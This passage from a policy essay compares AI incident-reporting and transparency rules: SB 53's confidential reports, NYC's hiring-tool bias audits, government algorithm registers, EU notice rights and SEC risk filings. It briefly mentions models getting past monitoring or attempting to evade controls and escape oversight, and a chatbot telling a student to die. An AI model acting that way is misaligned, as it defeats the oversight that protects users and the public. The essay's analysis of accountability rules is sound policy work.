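Supporters of confidential reports argue that companies will be more candid if their reports are not made public. Many near misses leave no trace outside the company, which could easily decide that a doubtful case falls below the reporting threshold. Another argument for confidentiality is that a published account of how a model got past its monitoring could help someone repeat the attack. SB 53 requires officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before they share a report even with other parts of government.

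The main objection is that outsiders cannot tell whether a secret reporting system works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The yearly summary may not settle this, because if it lists no incidents, readers will not know whether none occurred or companies failed to report them. Few companies train models this large, so officials may also have to keep the summary vague to avoid identifying them.

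Aviation's confidential reporting system is a weaker precedent for these laws than it first appears, because it mainly covers near misses and excludes accidents. The California and New York laws cover few near misses, and they keep company reports secret even when somebody has died.

The crash order suggests that companies will file reports under their own names if the law requires it. But a crash usually has other witnesses, so hiding one is risky, as Cruise discovered. A laboratory may hold the only evidence of a near miss, which makes the case for confidentiality much stronger there. The case for confidentiality is weakest for wrong benefit decisions. A benefits office could reasonably refuse to publish details that would help people cheat its scoring system, but it could still publish the error rate and the number of people affected. Claimants need that information to know they may have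 grounds for appeal.

For the AI systems it supervises directly, the EU's AI Office must publish its decisions against companies, including their names and any penalties. Under this rule, the public would learn about an incident only if it led to a formal decision, which could take years. Lawmakers could also keep a report confidential while a company repairs the fault and then require publication by a fixed date, but none of the five rules does this.

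### Proposals for wider reporting

Zaheed Kara recommends in a GovAI brief that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Such a rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach without any argument over catastrophic risk. But developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and if they had to report every failed attempt to evade a control, officials could receive too many reports to notice the few that mattered. The law would still need a severity threshold, though it could be lower than California's.

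Kara also wants independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses. These would address the main weakness of the Hugging Face inquiry, in which the company under investigation set the limits. To give investigators evidence, he proposes rules on what data developers must keep and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they had made them. Without that check, a report could be ignored, as the early warnings about Robodebt and Horizon were.

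Safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly, may be harder to make work. An aircraft pilot has a licence to protect, but SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for the largest developers, so a promise to waive it gives them little reason to report. Protection from lawsuits would be a stronger incentive, but it could leave victims without compensation. Kara recommends only a trial scheme, which seems sensible given how little anyone knows about the likely effects.

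Some proposals revive ideas that California already rejected. State senator Scott Wiener believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. The bill would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to the California State Assembly, SB 53 also included independent audits, starting in 2030, until its supporters removed them to reduce opposition.

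Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that federal law imposes no general duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice of some leaks of personal data. A wrong benefit score may involve neither a cybersecurity incident nor a data leak, so these rules may not cover it. One bill in Congress would require AI companies to report AI behaviour such as attempts to escape human oversight.

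None of these proposals would do much about diffuse harm. They apply to developers of the most powerful models and are mostly triggered by a particular event, while a benefits office can do great damage with a simple statistical model that works as its designers intended. Rules on keeping data and checking repairs would also be useful for diffuse harm, but lawmakers would need a different trigger.

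A law could require an agency to report when the error rate in a random sample of its decisions passes a fixed limit, or when tribunals have rejected its method 10 times for the same reason. Robodebt would have reached the second limit by the end of May 2017. Like the crash order, this rule would not depend on the operator admitting that its software was at fault. But an agency could stay below the second limit by cancelling debts just before a hearing, so the count would have to include cases that it dropped after someone appealed.

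## Public registers, bias audits and company filings

A duty to report errors above a fixed limit only helps if somebody knows that an agency uses software. Some laws therefore make organisations publish information about routine use, such as which systems they run, how they have tested them or what could go wrong. These laws seem better suited to diffuse harm, because they apply even when there is no incident to report. But they often let an organisation decide whether it has anything to publish.

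### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties for an employer that uses such software to choose people for jobs or promotion:

- It must hire an independent auditor each year to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.
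- It must post a summary of the results on its website.
- It must tell candidates that it will use the tool.

The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool lets through 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.70. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city sets no minimum. Under its guidance, employers do not have to act on the results, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. The ratio also misses errors that affect every group equally, so a tool that rejected good applicants at random would score about 1.0.

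In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested whether job applicants could find employers' bias audit reports and notices to candidates. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

Missing audits may not mean that many employers are breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One counts the score as half of each decision, with a quarter each for experience and the interview, while the other counts all three equally. Only the first has to publish an audit, and outsiders cannot see how either employer weights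 the score.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. If only 18 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, all 18 complied, but if 180 did, 90% of them broke the law. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city.

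The search was also limited to employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The published audits were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level. Some auditors' clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search.

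Employers have a clear reason to hide a bad audit result, because publishing it could help someone sue them for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, unless each job or applicant counts as a separate violation, which the law does not specify. Surgeons in New York could improve their published death rates by refusing the sickest patients, but an employer with a bad audit can avoid publishing any figure.

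*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Employers may leave out data from certain periods if they disclose it. They may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This exclusion removed about 20% of the ratios in the published reports, mostly those for Indigenous people. A ratio based on a handful of applicants would mean little, but omitting it leaves the smallest groups with no information.

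### Two complaints in two years

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waits for complaints before it enforces the law. It received two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department invites people to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit. But applicants who never received a notice usually do not know that the employer used a tool, so they are among the least likely to complain, even though they have the best grounds.

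In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's work. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's public helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. McCubbins and Schwartz's fire alarms depend on people being able to notice a violation and report it easily, and job applicants in New York could do neither.

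The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, none of them proven. All 32 companies had published an audit, which is how the department knew about them. Employers that published nothing escaped this check, so the law exposed them to less scrutiny than employers that tried to comply.

Mayuga (2025), the department's commissioner at the time, told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The department accepted in full 10 of the 13 recommendations from the state's review, but it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely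 to find any with two complaints and such weak checks.

Enforcement may now improve. The city has given the department more money, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), and the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The law's first two years are therefore better evidence about a disclosure rule with almost no enforcement than about disclosure rules in general.

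### Outside audits that name the product

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, although most of them lease their software from vendors. A vendor could correct a fault for all its customers at once, but it has no duty to publish anything.

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited three commercial face analysis products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies when they published the results.

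Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and added two companies. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | – | 22.5% |

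All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within months, and the gap in error rates between groups narrowed. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not cover, did worse than the others. This fits the idea that publicity led to the improvements, but Amazon and Kairos may have been improving too, since there were no earlier results to compare. The named companies also knew which test to prepare for, and a product tuned to photographs of politicians may do less well on other faces. Fewer errors also don't necessarily mean less harm, since police could use more accurate face analysis to watch more people.

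Even so, the audit avoided the main problems of the New York law. The researchers chose the products, so no company could declare itself exempt. They tested every product on the same faces, which made the results easy to compare. Customers who disliked a result could buy from a competitor. Few of these advantages apply to a benefits office.

### Registers of government software

Public registers are meant to let outsiders find out which systems a government runs. The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022. An entry typically gives a system's purpose, the body that uses it, its legal basis, its data and the role of staff in decisions. Records under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard include similar details, along with risks and how the department has tried to reduce them. The standard applies to tools that strongly influence decisions about the public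 or interact directly with the public.

Both registers started out far from complete. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government, including experiments, and found about 5% of them in the register. The UK made its standard mandatory for central government departments in February 2024, but by January 2025 public bodies had published only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. These figures are almost two years old, so both registers may now be much fuller.

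According to City & State (2026), New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesman said the March 2026 annual report documented a record number of tools. As with a rising count of incidents, that could mean more use, better reporting or both. A law passed in November 2025 adds a public directory of the city's AI systems once a new oversight office has reviewed them (New York City Council, *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office*, 2025). A state law now requires local governments, school districts and public universities to disclose on their websites any tools that automate employment decisions, according to *Legislative Victory* (2026), a leaflet from the union CSEA.

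The number of entries does not show whether a register has led anyone to correct a system. To show that, somebody would have to trace a change back to a person who had read an entry, or compare similar systems inside and outside the register. Two well-known discoveries came about in other ways:

- **Rotterdam.** The city stopped using a model that ranked people on welfare for fraud checks in 2021, after its own audit office had criticised the model. The national register did not exist yet.
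- **The UK.** In 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal analysis of software that flags benefit claims for fraud checks. The analysis had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

In both cases, the important information was about results, which a register entry can leave out and still be complete. An entry for Robodebt could have described its purpose, data and legal basis without showing that any debts were false. But if the entry had also explained how the software calculated income, a welfare lawyer might have spotted the averaging before the first letters went out. Registers therefore seem most useful to specialists who know what to ask next.

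In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane proposes extending the UK standard so that departments also report incidents in their own use of AI. This would add information about results, but it would depend on departments recognising and admitting their own errors.

### Telling the person concerned

Victims have to search a register themselves, whereas a notice is sent to them. Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people must tell them so. If a decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can also demand an explanation of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

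These rights directly address attribution. The shift worker whose benefit payments stopped would learn that software had scored him. He might also learn from the explanation that his uneven income had raised the score, and he could respond with his shift rota. But he would not learn how often the software makes the same mistake, and the office could correct his case without correcting anyone else's.

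The rights also have large gaps. Like the duty to report incidents, they apply only to high-risk systems, so they will have little effect before December 2027 and will not cover software that follows fixed rules. And if an office never considers a person for a benefit, that person may receive no decision to ask about.

Older European law fills some of these gaps. The EU's data protection rules give people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions made entirely by computer, including those that follow simple rules. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, which makes it harder for an organization to avoid this duty by having a person approve each result. In 2025 the court ruled that companies must explain, in a way the person can understand, the procedure they actually used.

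Ben-Shahar and Schneider would expect most people to ignore such notices, and New York's experience partly supports them. The students clicked through an average of 17 web pages looking for a notice and often found none. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by a partner in the study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. But New York's notices come before the decision, when an applicant who objects may have no option but to give up on the job. Someone who gets a notice in a letter stopping their payments has a strong reason to read it and a decision to appeal.

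### What companies tell their investors

Companies that sell shares in the United States already publish warnings about their AI. They must describe their *material* risks in filings with the SEC, and they can be liable for misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold shares.

This standard is called *financial materiality*. Its supporters argue that harm to other people eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales, so investors will hear about it. Supporters of *impact materiality* want companies to also disclose risks to the people they affect, even if those risks never cost the company anything. Suppose a vendor's software wrongly costs 20,000 claimants $500 each. The total, $10 million, is 0.02% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion. Investors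 could reasonably ignore it even if the company had to repay every dollar. Under impact materiality, the harm to the 20,000 claimants would be enough reason to disclose the risk.

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether harms do reach the filings:

1. They took the 9,001 incidents in their merged database and identified the companies that had supplied or used each system.
2. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 of these companies and picked out the passages that mention AI.
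3. Language models sorted the incidents and the passages into the same 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. A human who checked samples of both mostly agreed.
4. For each incident, they checked whether the company had disclosed that risk type beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing.

Only 1,901 incidents had filings both before and after them. In half of these, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident. In 44.5% it disclosed the risk both before and after, and in 5.2% only afterwards. In November 2024, Alphabet's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a kind of harm that the company's filings had mentioned. The same month, changes to Google's search results cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and neither filing mentioned that kind of harm.

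Disclosure varied widely by the kind of harm. Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, which include false answers, unreliable software and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. For discrimination and privacy, the figure was a little under half. Differences in how many risks each company listed don't fully explain the gap. Randomly shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents gave an expected prior disclosure rate of 29% for harms to society, but the actual rate was 1%.

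Allmendinger and colleagues think the likely explanation is whether anyone can make the company pay. A person who suffers discrimination can complain or sue, but damage to public debate rarely gives anyone grounds to do either. However, they observed filings, not costs, so they cannot rule out that some of these harms cost companies money. A wrong benefit score would probably belong in the middle group, because its victims could sue but often do not know they can.

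### More warnings, but not more information

The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. It fell because the number of incidents with a disclosed type rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70 in early 2026, while the number with an undisclosed type stayed at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter.

Companies also did not seem to be learning from their own mistakes. Most began to warn about AI at around the same time, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In the study, companies started to disclose a risk type 972 times, and only 6% of those disclosures came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company.

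Many of the warnings are also vague. Microsoft wrote in a January 2023 filing that "AI algorithms may be flawed", and this counted as disclosing the risk before its Bing chatbot began producing false information. In a sample of 94 incidents that companies' filings had covered both before and after they happened, the matched passage described the right kind of harm in 89. But almost half of these valid matches relied on a general sentence like Microsoft's. Companies reported only 1.7% of the matched incidents themselves. When they had already disclosed the type of risk, 45% of the passages stayed the same after the incident, and another 44% changed without adding anything about the risk.

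The results depend partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the undisclosed share falls from 50% to 42%. If any mention of harm from AI counts as disclosure, it falls to 26%. The sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Failing to disclose a risk does not necessarily break the law, because one incident may be trivial for a very large company.

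The mine safety filings appeared to reduce injuries, but they are a poor guide to what these warnings could achieve because they contain figures that investors can compare. A sentence about flawed algorithms could appear in almost any technology company's filing. For 365 of the 951 incidents whose risk type appeared in a filing, the relevant passages named only the company as a victim.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest two remedies. Regulators could make harm to the public expensive enough to matter to investors, for instance through fines. Or lawmakers could require impact materiality in company reporting. European sustainability reporting already includes it, although none of its ten topics is specifically about AI. Fines work only once a regulator learns of the harm and traces it to a company. Impact materiality avoids that problem in theory, but the company would still decide which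 harms are serious enough to mention.

### Which missing step each rule supplies

These rules apply at different stages between a harm and its correction. The table gives a rough judgement of how each one works now, or should work once the EU's rules apply.

| Rule | Detects harm | Traces it to a system | Draws attention | Costs the operator something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's bias audits | Only differences between groups | If the applicant receives a notice | Little, since results are scattered over employers' websites | Fines, if the city enforces the law |
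| Outside audits of named products | Yes, if outsiders can test the product | Yes | Often, through the press | Customers may leave |
| Public registers | Rarely | Helps people who already suspect a system | Little | Nothing directly |
| Notices and explanations | Errors that the person can recognise | Yes, one case at a time | Little | Appeals and claims |
| Company filings | Rarely | Rarely, because most warnings are general | Among investors | Only if investors expect a loss |

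Outside audits do best in the table but are hardest to apply to government systems. Printing a system's register number on every letter about a decision it influenced would be a cheap way to improve oversight of these systems. A charity with 50 letters about stopped benefits might otherwise treat them as separate complaints about the same office. With the number, it could see that they all involved the same software, look up the supplier, and find out which other offices use it.
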